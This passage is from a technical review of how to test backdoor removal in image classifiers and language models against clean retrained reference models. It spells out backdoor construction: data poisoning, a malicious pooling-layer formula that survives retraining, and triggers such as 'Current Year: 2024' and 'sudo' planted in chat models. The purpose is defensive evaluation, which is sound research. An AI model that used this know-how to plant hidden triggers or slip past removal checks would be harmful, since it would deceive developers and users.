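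SSD's loss of 8.94 points took the backdoored network from 90.52% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to about 81.6%. Retrained networks scored about 91.3%, so measuring accuracy on clean images is enough to tell the two apart. SSD, the only method that removed the backdoor with a short list, therefore fails the comparison with a clean model. Retraining matches A(D∖F) by construction but leaves the backdoor working.

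Goel and colleagues still treat retraining without any of the poison, A(D∖P), as the best outcome. They propose to score other methods by how much of the poison each needs on its list to reach, say, 90% of that model's corrected accuracy. They reject only retraining on the data that remains after deleting a partial list. In their view, having only a partial list makes the problem different in kind from privacy unlearning. Privacy unlearning is hard because retraining takes so much computation, whereas a defender with a partial list must also infer from a sample what the rest of the poison does, and no amount of computation guarantees that.

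Newer methods try to reach the same target with less information about which data is bad. REM adds new neurons to the network, steers the effect of the bad data into them and discards them. Schoepf and colleagues report that it does well with as little as 10% of the bad data identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes one gradient step away from the data to forget, resets the weights most closely tied to it and fine-tunes. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, the paper reports high corrected accuracy with only ten of them identified. Its stated aim is to approximate a model trained without any of the manipulated data.

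### Backdoors that survive retraining

Even A(D∖P) is a sound reference only if the backdoor came in through the data. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid one in the design of the network. Their image classifier has a pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values before the final layers. They replaced it with a version that also has a direct connection to the input image:

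added signal = avgpool((e^(β·img) − δ)^α) · avgpool((e^(−β·img) − δ)^α)

Here img holds pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and α, β and δ are constants unrelated to the privacy parameters. With the values from the first prototype (β = δ = 1, α = 10), the first bracket is about 224 for a white pixel, 0.01 for a black one and zero for mid-grey. The second bracket swaps the values for white and black. The product is therefore large only where white and black pixels sit side by side, as in the small checkerboard that serves as the trigger. On ordinary images the layer adds almost nothing, so training proceeds as usual. When the checkerboard appears, the layer adds a signal large enough to overwhelm the later layers. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer results, because that depends on weights the defender has yet to train.

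Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of backdoor, made by poisoning the data, editing the weights by hand or adding the malicious layer. They then reset every weight, as a defender might, and retrained the networks on a dataset of face photographs. After this, the networks with poisoned or hand-edited backdoors reacted to the checkerboard no more than a network that had never been backdoored. In networks with the malicious layer, the checkerboard still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same persistence for backdoors in a network's operators, the basic operations of its computation.

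Comparing such a network with a clean reference model of the same design would be falsely reassuring. Both networks fail on the checkerboard, so the base rate is as high as the ASR and the difference between them is near zero. A removal method that did nothing would pass with ε = δ = 0.

The order of the training data can also create a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Shumailov and others that leaves every training example intact and changes only how the examples are sampled during training. The set of poisoned examples, P, is then empty, and a defender who retrains with the attacker's data-loading code may repeat the attack.

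Starting weights cause a more ordinary version of the problem. Developers often begin from a downloaded model, and some popular software libraries do this by default. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers for German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, but one from poisoned data faded slowly. A developer who "retrains" from the same backdoored download starts with the backdoor each time, even if the new training data is clean.

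All these cases call for a different reference, as with the tampered random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues consider. If A₀ is the training procedure as it would have run without interference, with an honest design, sampling order and starting weights, the target becomes A₀(C), where C is the clean data. When the attacker only poisoned data, A₀ and A are the same, so the target is still A(C).

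This repairs the definition, but it requires the defender to know what the attacker changed. The malicious pooling layer has fixed constants and no trained weights, so two networks can have weights of the same shape, and even the same values, while only one has the backdoor. "Weights included" therefore has to mean that a tester compares the whole computation. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, no mainstream benchmark labels the malicious parts of such networks, so researchers have little to practise on.

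### When the trigger is a natural feature

Even if the attacker only added photographs, someone still has to decide which ones are poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the data alone can't settle this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the labels as "cat". A network trained on the result tends to label other objects and animals "cat" when they have a hat on them. Yet the altered photographs are correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, which an honest contributor might have supplied. If the same dataset could arise with or without an attacker, examining it can't show whether there was one.

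Every detection method therefore assumes something about attacks or about clean data. Spectral signatures, for example, relies on poisoned images standing apart in the network's internal representations, and an attacker who knows this can design images that blend in. Methods that reconstruct triggers often assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Others look for examples that make the model less accurate on clean data, but correctly labelled poison doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

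Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, such as "contains a red square", they define g_φ(k) as the average output on examples with that feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The output is a margin, roughly how far the model favours the label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

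s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

To see what these curves look like, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less compute to find and delete the examples that share the strongest feature. The argument for the assumption is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. But every dataset has a strongest feature, so the same rule would pick out legitimate examples in data that no one has attacked.

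The function g_φ(k) is also a way to interpret what Goel and colleagues found. If the curve for the white pixels is already flat by 100 examples, deleting 400 of the 500 examples barely changes the model.

This argument is a weaker objection to the retraining standard than it first appears. The definition of A(D∖P) needs P to be a definite set, and P is the set of examples the attacker planted, whether or not anyone can recognise them. The argument is serious for a defender who has only the finished dataset. That defender doesn't know which examples were planted, so they can't build the reference model from the data without a further assumption, which may be wrong.

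The standard requires removing only the effect of the attacker's data. Suppose the collection held 50 genuine photographs of cats in hats before the attacker added 500. A model retrained without the 500 might still lean towards "cat" when it sees a hat. Under the standard, this leaning is part of the base rate, so a treated model may keep it. A defender who wants hats to have no effect must aim instead for a model retrained without the genuine photographs too.

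### Safe models that differ from a retrained one

A model can be safe without resembling anything that retraining would produce. For example, a company could replace its backdoored classifier with a clean one licensed from a competitor. The new classifier would have no backdoor from the old training data, but a tester could easily distinguish it from A(D∖P).

Much of the standard's strictness comes from privacy, where any trace of a deleted record is a harm. But Goel and colleagues point out that nobody needs to keep poisoned data secret, so a detectable trace matters only if it lets the trigger work or helps someone restore the backdoor. They ask whether future methods could offer guarantees on corrected and clean accuracy instead of guarantees that two distributions match.

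One could also keep only the first inequality of the formal bound, which limits how much more often treated models may have a property than clean reference models, and apply it only to harmful properties. For example, if 1% of clean reference models have an ASR above 10%, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, at most about 1.6% of treated models may have one. Treated models that are more robust than clean ones would no longer count as failures. However, this version needs a separate accuracy requirement, like the one Sekhari and colleagues added, and someone has to list the harmful properties beforehand. Closeness in distribution over whole models covers every property, including ones nobody has thought to test, which is the best argument for keeping the full standard as the ideal even when a weaker one would do.

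How much weaker the standard can be depends on how people will use the model. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) leaves a backdoored network's weights unchanged and adds a filter that checks its internal features. When an input's features look unusual compared with those of clean images, the filter replaces them with the average features of the classes the attacker did not target. Across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell to 7.1%. Yu explicitly distinguishes suppressing the backdoor from deleting data, and judges success by ASR, clean accuracy and accuracy on the target class.

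The filter might be enough for a classifier that customers can only query, provided it catches the trigger. Yu reports failures on a trigger that warps the image and against attackers who adapt to the filter. If the company releases the weights, anyone who runs them without the filter has the original backdoor. The comparison with a clean model therefore has to cover at least everything that users or attackers will be able to access.

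In practice, models that stop responding to the trigger but differ from the reference have often been worse than it. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) introduces CUTS, a method that works without training data. In a CIFAR-10 test with 10% corruption, CUTS reduced ASR from 100% to 2.2% but left accuracy at 77.7%, compared with 95.8% for the reference model. In the same test, Potion, a successor to SSD, reached 1.0% ASR but only 18.2% accuracy, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

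### Weaknesses that clean models share

A retrained model may also be too weak a standard. Khaddaj and colleagues found that they could make an ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else, although nobody had tampered with the training data. They also cite a finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either object much like a planted trigger. Retraining without poison would leave both effects in place, because poison didn't cause them, so a treated model that matches the retrained one would have them too.

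A test for backdoor removal should not require a method to fix the model's weakness to antlers, even though that weakness is real. If it did, a failure would no longer show whether the attacker's influence survived. Comparing the treated model with a clean one is useful partly because it separates that influence from other weaknesses. When antlers mislead both models equally often, the fault lies in the ordinary data or in the way such networks learn, and someone should fix it in every model trained that way. A match with a clean model rules out damage from the attack, but it does not show that the model is safe.

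Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the same kind of answer for language models. They consider the objection that nobody may want to deploy a retrained model, since it might invent an answer because the deleted data held the facts, or still give the "forgotten" answer because the same facts appear elsewhere in the training data. They accept both points and reply that unlearning is meant only to remove the influence of particular data. Anyone who wants the model to decline a question regardless of what it learned elsewhere is setting a policy, and should test whether the model complies with it.

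### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained with a precisely specified set of examples left out. They allow different measures of closeness, including (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, but the reference is always the retrained model. They would give methods with other goals different names, such as alignment for training a model to refuse, suppression for lowering the probability of certain outputs, and editing for overwriting facts. They are concerned that a blanket refusal can score well on a test of forgetting even though a retrained model would have answered.

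Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use the words almost the other way round. They use "untraining" for matching a model retrained without the listed examples, which Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning. They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour when the list contains only some examples of it. The reference for unlearning is a model retrained without any training example of that behaviour, listed or not, so the two goals coincide if the list is complete. They classify backdoor removal and the experiments of Goel and colleagues as unlearning.

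Their account of influence explains why untraining does so little for a backdoor. The memorisation score of a training example x with label y compares models trained with and without it:

mem(x) = Pr[model trained on D gives y for x] − Pr[model trained on D∖{x} gives y for x]

A related score, cross-influence, measures how much x changes the answers for other examples. If 500 poisoned images teach the same trigger, a model trained without one of them would very likely still give the attacker's label for that image and for any other image with the trigger, so both of that image's scores are close to zero. Triantafillou and colleagues note that correctly untraining such an example leaves the model as it is. When Goel and colleagues retrained without 50 or even 300 of the images, they got the result that untraining is defined to produce.

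The choice of goal also determines which tests make sense. A membership inference attack, a standard privacy test, tries to determine whether particular examples were in the training data. If it finds no sign of the listed images, untraining may have succeeded, but the backdoor could still be intact because the unlisted images are enough to sustain it.

The two papers disagree less about the reference model for a backdoor than their vocabulary suggests. Yoon and colleagues also discuss poisoning, and they expect retraining with all the poison removed to eliminate the behaviour it induced. They treat a trigger response as a "derived capability", something the model learned from the data that extends beyond the examples themselves, so testing only on the deleted examples would miss it. They also cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which unlearning methods often failed to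 remove the effects of poison, even though every sample they were given to unlearn was poisoned.

Yoon and colleagues require a precisely specified set to forget, which a defender who has found only a tenth of the poison can't supply. Triantafillou and colleagues accept a partial list, but concede that it may not be enough to identify the behaviour to remove. For example, fifty images with white pixels in the corner suggest one trigger, but the attacker may have planted a second one elsewhere. This difficulty largely disappears in an experiment, because researchers can give the removal method only a small part of the list and still exclude all the listed poison when training the reference model. They can then test the method with the partial information a defender would have and still compare its result with an exact target.

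Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data. This excludes abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from almost any photograph. Poison fits the definition unusually well, because someone made each example to plant the backdoor. A backdoor built into a malicious pooling layer falls outside it, because the behaviour doesn't come from any training example. With no examples to remove, the prescribed reference is the backdoored model itself.

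## Building a fair clean reference model

Training a fair clean reference model takes care even when all the poisoned data is known, because leaving that data out can change other things about the training run. Any such change may later look like a trace of the backdoor or cancel out a real trace.

### Dropping the poisoned examples or restoring the originals

Unlearning theory calls for deleting the poisoned examples, and Newatia and colleagues define their reference that way. Xu and colleagues instead restore each poisoned example to its original. Both procedures give the same dataset if the attacker only added examples. Gu and colleagues, for example, pasted yellow squares onto copies of stop-sign images, so deleting the copies brings back the original collection. The datasets differ if the attacker overwrote existing examples.

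The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker might choose 50 images from each class, add a trigger to all 500 and label them class 0. This changes the labels of 450 images, since the other 50 were already in class 0.

| Training set | Images | Labels in class 0 | Labels in each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50,000 | 5,450 | 4,950 |
| Poison dropped | 49,500 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
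| Originals restored | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the poisoned data, class 0 has about 10% more labels than any other class, while in both references the classes are equal. If a clean model gives an image equal probability of belonging to class 0 or class 1, a classifier that followed the label frequencies would give odds of 5,450 to 4,950, or 52.4% for class 0. The effect on ordinary images should be smaller, because the extra labels all belong to images with the trigger. Every class has 4,950 labels among the images without the trigger, so a network that had learned the trigger perfectly should not favour class 0 on those images. Real networks don't separate the two kinds of image perfectly, so part of any difference in outputs may come from class balance alone.

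More poison makes this worse. Benchmarks often poison 10% of the data, and the same even draw would give 9,500 labels to class 0 and 4,500 to every other class. Dropping the poison would also shrink the training set by a tenth, which can lower accuracy by itself. A tester could check how much balance matters by training another control on the same images with the attacker's labels but without the trigger. That control would probably overstate the effect, since the network could not link the extra labels to a trigger.

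In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images of the target class but keeps their correct labels. The poisoned dataset stays balanced, but deleting the altered images unbalances it. *SCR* tests one such attack that alters half of the target class in CIFAR-10. Deleting those images leaves 2,500 in that class and 5,000 in each of the others.

Some attacks also put the trigger, or a variant of it, on images that keep their correct labels, to make the backdoor more selective or harder to detect. These cover images can outnumber the mislabelled ones. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, *SCR* uses 5% poisoned images and 10% covers. A reference model that kept the covers would have trained on thousands of warped images with correct labels, so it would probably have an unusually low base rate. The attacker planted the covers too, so they belong on the list of data to remove.

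When an attack overwrites existing examples, restoring the originals is usually the better choice because it preserves the dataset's size, balance and order. But the reference then learns from 500 correctly labelled images that the removal method may never have had. Training one reference of each kind shows whether this matters.

### Matching the rest of the training run

Deleting the poisoned images shifts the remaining images into different batches and changes the number of training steps. With Aramandla's batches of 128 images and 200 epochs (passes through the data), training takes 78,200 steps on 50,000 images and 77,400 on 49,500. A tester can keep the number of steps the same, but then training uses each remaining image about 1% more often. The tester can also keep the original batches and give the poisoned images zero weight in the loss, which preserves both the order and the number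 of steps.

The random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Using the same seed for the backdoored model and its reference takes no extra work, but the benefit is limited because the two runs still diverge. The first poisoned image changes the weights slightly, and every later update starts from those changed weights. Xu and colleagues report that pairing models by seed did not narrow their confidence intervals.

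A mismatch in hyperparameters can distort the comparison far more. BackdoorBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, trains its models for 100 epochs and by default lowers the learning rate gradually. Xu and colleagues found that for three attacks, including WaNet, the settings schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. The attacks' own code schedules that reduction within runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. Switching WaNet to the default schedule raised the accuracy of a practically clean network from 91.50% to 94.18%. A researcher who compared a WaNet model with a reference trained on the default settings would therefore see a gap of up to 2.7 points that the poison did not cause.

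The same setting explains part of the 3.4% accuracy improvement reported for a defence called CGD on WaNet models. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD on practically clean networks, it raised accuracy by 2.43 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points under the default one. Much of the improvement seems to have come from finishing the training. The schedule also affects how easily a backdoor can be removed. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation removed a BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs with the gradual schedule, but in only 15 of 33 without it.

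The reference must also start from weights that were never trained on poisoned data, either random or from a clean download. Aramandla's retraining baseline starts from scratch or from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model) and may stop once the attack success rate (ASR) is low enough. If the checkpoint was trained on poisoned data, the result is another treated model and can't serve as the reference. Training of the reference also shouldn't stop at a low ASR, because that stopping rule itself lowers the base rate.

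Selecting finished references by their ASR has a similar effect. BackdoorBench does not accept a poison rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues usually built their clean twins with ten poisoned images and kept only those with an ASR below 5%. For an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture, ten images raised ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for networks that had seen none. But the 5% limit would also have rejected the clean network of Tran and colleagues, which had a base rate of 8.00% for cats. Using no poisoned images avoids the problem. In one test, using such twins changed the measured side effects of the defences by at most 0.35 points.

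### Why one reference is not enough

A single clean reference model is one draw from the distribution that the formal standard describes. In a 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues compared the average accuracy of all their clean models with that of their poisoned models. Poisoning usually lowered accuracy by less than one point, and in the worst case by about two.

Ordinary variation between training runs can easily look like a gap of that size. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 data and reached 89.42% accuracy. The backdoored versions averaged 89.64% across six attacks. Poison is unlikely to have improved the network, so chance probably lowered the clean run's accuracy a little or raised that of the others.

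Each repetition should cover the whole experiment, including the choice of images to poison and the removal step. The removal method can be the main source of variation. Over eleven repetitions by Xu and colleagues, adversarial neuron pruning lowered the accuracy of clean twins by an average of 2.49 points, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60. The number of reference models needed depends on how small a difference the test has to detect.

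### The treated clean control

A treated clean control shows which changes a removal method would make to any model. With it, the tester has four models to compare: poisoned and clean, each before and after treatment. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. The accuracies below follow from the averages they report for two defences, fine-tuning and SAU, which trains the model to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs:

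| Clean accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning: before | Fine-tuning: after | SAU: before | SAU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | 93.71 | 91.01 |
| Backdoored model | 91.65 | 90.64 | 91.65 | 90.26 |
| Gap | 2.06 | 2.94 | 2.06 | 0.75 |

Papers on defences usually print only the change in the backdoored model, a loss of 1.01 points for fine-tuning and 1.39 for SAU. The clean twin's loss measures the method's side effects, which are 0.13 points for fine-tuning and 2.70 for SAU. The gap before treatment shows how much the attack had already lowered accuracy, and the gap after treatment compares the treated model with its treated clean control. Subtracting one loss from the other gives a difference in differences:

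(loss of the backdoored model) − (loss of the clean model) = (gap after) − (gap before)

Fine-tuning widened the gap by 0.88 points, while SAU narrowed it by about 1.3. SAU's treated model is close to its control mainly because SAU damaged the control. Against the untreated clean twin, SAU's model falls 3.45 points short and the fine-tuned model 3.07. A tester needs both comparisons because SAU does better than fine-tuning against the control but worse against the untreated twin.

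The backdoored model started about two points lower in accuracy than the clean one, and a lower start can itself change how much a model loses. Xu and colleagues therefore do not treat the difference in differences as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. When they lowered the accuracy of clean models in two other ways, the resulting corrections had opposite signs. The gap after treatment is a more direct measure of indistinguishability because it compares the two finished models.

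The four-way comparison also works for ASR. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures ASR on backdoored and matching clean models with the same triggered test images, which gives the two untreated cells. The treated cells can change the conclusion. Suppose a method lowers ASR from 99% to 3% in the backdoored model and from 8% to 1% in the clean one. The treated backdoored model still gives the attacker's answer three times as often as the treated clean model, so some of the backdoor may remain, even though 3% seems safe compared with the untreated clean model's 8%.

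For a fair control, the removal method must run on the clean model exactly as it ran on the backdoored one, including with the same amount of trusted data. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a clean network lost 3.79 points when fine-pruning could use 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when it could use all of it.

Tuning is harder because a clean model has no backdoor to tune against. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) selects the training images that a network learns most easily, assuming they are poisoned, then runs training in reverse on them. In a clean dataset, none of the selected images are poisoned. *Trap and Replace* (2022) reports a considerable loss of accuracy when ABL ran on clean data, although the original ABL paper had reported no significant drop. *Trap and Replace* suggests that the original experiments used different hyperparameters for clean and poisoned data. If the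 hyperparameters differ, the control no longer measures the side effects of the treatment that the backdoored model received.

Something similar may explain conflicting results for adversarial neuron pruning. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), the method lowered a clean CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.12% to 83.09%, four times the average loss of 2.49 points that Xu and colleagues measured on clean twins. Xu and colleagues chose how much to prune by checking attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender can't do. When they used a rule that didn't depend on attack success rate, the average loss rose to 6.44 points.

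Other methods first check whether the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, found none in the clean network of *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* and left its accuracy at 93.12%. That is a fair result for the method as a whole, but it doesn't measure the side effects of the repair step. Xu and colleagues therefore also forced the repair on clean twins, which lowered their accuracy by 3.40 points. In their BadNets experiments, the detector raised a false alarm on five of eleven twins.

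The control is also useful to someone who has to decide whether to treat a downloaded model. If the model has a backdoor with probability p, then

expected loss = (1 − p) · (loss on a clean model) + p · (loss on a backdoored model)

With p = 1%, SAU would cost 2.69 points on average, nearly twice the 1.39 that a conventional results table would show.

### Random, oracle and full-clean controls

When a defence filters the training data and then retrains, the tester can build a different kind of control by changing which images are deleted. *SCR* compares its filter with three alternatives. Random removal deletes randomly chosen images, matching the number the filter deleted from each labelled class. Oracle removal deletes exactly the poisoned images, and the full-clean control uses the original dataset.

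| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Target-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 94.58 | 93.56 | 92.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Oracle removal | 94.87 | 1.11 | 95.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | SCR filter | 94.61 | 0.54 | 92.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full clean | 94.97 | Not reported | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 74.34 | 66.52 | 74.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Oracle removal | 74.62 | 0.20 | 89.89 |
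| CIFAR-100 | SCR filter | 74.75 | 0.08 | 86.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full clean | 74.54 | Not reported | 87.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 62.87 | 59.59 | 67.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Oracle removal | 62.98 | 1.12 | 88.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SCR filter | 63.11 | 0.12 | 85.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Full clean | 62.96 | Not reported | 82.00 |

Random removal rules out the possibility that deleting this much data and retraining would break the backdoor regardless of which images were deleted. It still removes some poison by chance, and a larger share when classes are small. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so a 1% attack that relabels 1,000 images brings the target class to 1,500. Deleting 1,000 of those at random removes about two-thirds of the poison, which may be why the average ASR fell to 59.59% on Tiny ImageNet but stayed above 93% on CIFAR-10.

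The filter's ASR is lower than the oracle's on every dataset, more likely because of class balance than because the filter improves on perfect removal. The filter deletes images only from classes it flags as suspicious, normally just the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, it wrongly flagged an average of 0.23% of the clean images, or about 230. If these all came from the target class, that class lost almost half of its clean images. A network trained on so few would predict the target label less often, with or without a trigger. The filter's target-class accuracies are also 2.3 to 3.6 points below the oracle's, which fits this explanation.

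The comparison between the oracle and the full-clean control is harder to interpret. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, but the oracle's target-class accuracy is 2.5 to 6.2 points higher. Deleting mislabelled images that came from other classes leaves the target class relatively large, which could raise its accuracy a little. But Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the 6.2-point difference amounts to about three images. The full-clean score of 82.00% is exactly 41 of the 50, which is consistent with testing a single network. Training several full-clean networks would show whether the difference is real, and running the triggered images through them would give the missing base rates.

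*SCR* also applied its filter to the three datasets before any poisoning. The filter flagged no class and deleted nothing, so in this case the treated clean control is the same as the full-clean model. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter, which deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model to recognise poison, slightly lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data, from 93.87% to 93.79% for a larger network and from 89.42% to 88.52% for the small one. The small backdoored networks lost 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the small clean network, so there is no sign that the poison increased the accuracy lost to treatment.

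### Substitutes when retraining is impossible

When nobody knows which examples are poisoned, or another training run on the original data isn't possible, the best substitute is an independently trained model with the same architecture and training recipe, built on data known to be clean. It can supply a base rate and, once treated, serve as a clean control. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the matched twins with other clean models. The error is the difference between two clean models, which averages out to zero over many of them. Its typical size was 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation and SAU, and 1.58 to 6.79 points for four less stable methods, including ABL and adversarial neuron pruning.

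One such model is therefore enough to detect a difference of several points after a stable treatment, but not a side effect as small as fine-tuning's 0.13 points. Adding more models reduces the random error, but not the bias from using a different training recipe, which is the same each time. Xu and colleagues found that a substitute with a different architecture was useful only for ranking defences.

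An earlier checkpoint of the suspect model comes second, if someone saved it before the poison entered. It shares the model's history until then, so it can show whether a strange response to some pattern was already there. But it has had less training, so any difference from the finished model reflects both the poison and all the ordinary data that came later. A defender who can continue training the checkpoint on clean data gets a much better comparison, a true clean reference for that stage of training.

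When the poison is scattered through the whole dataset, there is usually no such checkpoint. At a poison rate of 1%, the very first batch of 128 images contains at least one poisoned image about 72% of the time. Checkpoints are more useful when the attack came late, for example in data for fine-tuning an existing model. (Large language models, which few people can afford to train even once, need substitutes of their own.)

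Exact purification (EP) ranks last as a stand-in for a clean model. It fine-tunes the backdoored model on real triggered inputs with correct labels, so the defender must know the trigger. An EP model is still useful for calibrating a test, because it provides a score for a model trained directly against the backdoor. If a method that works without knowledge of the trigger scores much worse, it has probably left part of the backdoor that a defender could remove.

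However, an EP model began with the poisoned weights and may keep traces of them. It was also trained specifically on the trigger, so it may respond to the trigger with the attacker's answer less often than a clean model does. In that case, a treated model that matched the EP model would also differ from a clean one. The match also wouldn't rule out a second trigger, since EP trains only against the trigger the defender knows.

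## Comparing outputs on ordinary, triggered and poisoned inputs

The simplest way to compare a treated model with a clean reference model is to run both on the same inputs and check whether their answers match. The result depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks, since the treated model can match the reference on one kind of input and differ on another.

| Inputs | What a mismatch with the clean reference model suggests |
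|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | The poison or the removal method damaged the model in general |
| Triggered inputs | The backdoor still works, or another wrong answer has replaced the attacker's |
| Near-copies of the trigger | The method cancelled only the exact trigger |
| Inputs from the target class, with and without the trigger | The model avoids the attacker's label even where it is correct |
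| The poisoned training examples | The model still carries traces of those particular examples |

Testers exclude the target class from the attack success rate (ASR) because "speed limit" is the correct label for a speed-limit sign with or without a yellow square. Those signs are worth testing separately, because a removal method could train the model never to output "speed limit" when the square is present. That model would have an ASR of zero and might classify unmarked speed-limit signs correctly. Its error would appear only on speed-limit signs with the square, which a clean model would usually classify correctly.

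Near-copies of the yellow square could be larger, orange or in another corner. For a trigger phrase, they could be rewordings or translations. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which paraphrased or multilingual prompts recovered content that language models had supposedly forgotten. The clean reference model has to see the same near-copies, since a large enough square will confuse any sign detector. (Variants that a tester thinks up are a weaker test than inputs found by optimisation, which need separate treatment.)

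### Why avoiding the attacker's answer is not enough

ASR counts one answer and ignores what the model says instead. Suppose a clean reference model sees 100 stop signs with the yellow square and answers "stop" 90 times, "speed limit" 6 times and "warning" 4 times. A treated model answers "stop" 34 times, "speed limit" 6 times and "warning" 60 times. Its ASR equals the base rate exactly, yet it misreads two signs in three. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers picks this up:

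distance = ½ · Σ |treated model's share of answer c − clean model's share of answer c|

Here it is ½ · (0.56 + 0 + 0.56) = 0.56, so 56% of the answers would have to change for the shares to agree.

Free text has too many possible answers for such a tally, so the tester must first sort answers into categories. The choice of categories can determine the result. An independent researcher showed this by repeating two removal methods from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* on two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher taught each model to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", by fine-tuning it on a mix of ordinary and poisoned instructions.

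Both methods begin by finding the attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between words) that contribute most to the backdoor. The first method sets the output of those heads to zero. The second adds up the heads' average activations on poisoned prompts to form a "backdoor vector", then subtracts it from the activations of one layer.

The original paper counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence. The researcher used the same rule to compute the success rate on 256 new triggered prompts, and also had another language model sort every answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. On 280 answers checked by hand, the judge model was right 95.4% of the time and the researcher 96.1%.

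Zeroing 32 heads lowered Llama's ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%. However, 58 of the 256 answers were variant refusals such as "We are sorry", and counting every refusal puts the rate at about 99%. Subtracting the vector worked better, but by much less than ASR suggested. At layer 20, where Llama's ASR was lowest (under 5%), 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

The researcher therefore compared the share of good answers after removal with the share to expect if the trigger had no effect. These are the results for the vector method, with good answers counted at whichever layer gave the most:

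| Model | Reduction in ASR | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | Share of good answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30.5% | 65.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 20.7% | 73.8% | 28% |

Choosing the layer by ASR also gave the wrong setting, layer 20. At layer 11, Llama gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

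As the researcher zeroed more heads, both models also began to refuse harmless requests that had no trigger. Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts got worse from two zeroed heads onwards, but its attack success rate didn't fall noticeably until four. No setting improved either model's answers to triggered prompts without affecting its answers to ordinary ones.

The expected share in this experiment isn't a true clean reference, because the fine-tuning had made Qwen's answers to ordinary inputs worse. A copy of the original Qwen fine-tuned only on the ordinary instructions would be a better reference. It would also give some poor answers, and a treated model that matched it would give them about as often.

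Some benchmarks for unlearning in language models have the same weakness as ASR. MUSE, as Yoon and colleagues describe it, measures how much a model's answers overlap with the deleted text. Two of its criteria treat less overlap as better, although a retrained model might still overlap somewhat. TOFU avoids this by comparing the probabilities that the treated model and a retrained one assign to the correct answer relative to wrong ones. But several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and checked only that the treated model no longer gave the old answers.

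### When the attacker wants something the model already does

A clean model is unlikely to print an attacker's exact command by accident, so the base rate for that kind of backdoor is practically zero. The base rate can be much higher when the attacker wants something that models sometimes do anyway, such as complying with a harmful request.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in several words at a time, in any order. In two of the study's 40 backdoored models, the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt began with "sudo". The removal method finds the trigger, then fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its predictions for a prompt with the trigger match the backdoored model's predictions for the same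 prompt without it.

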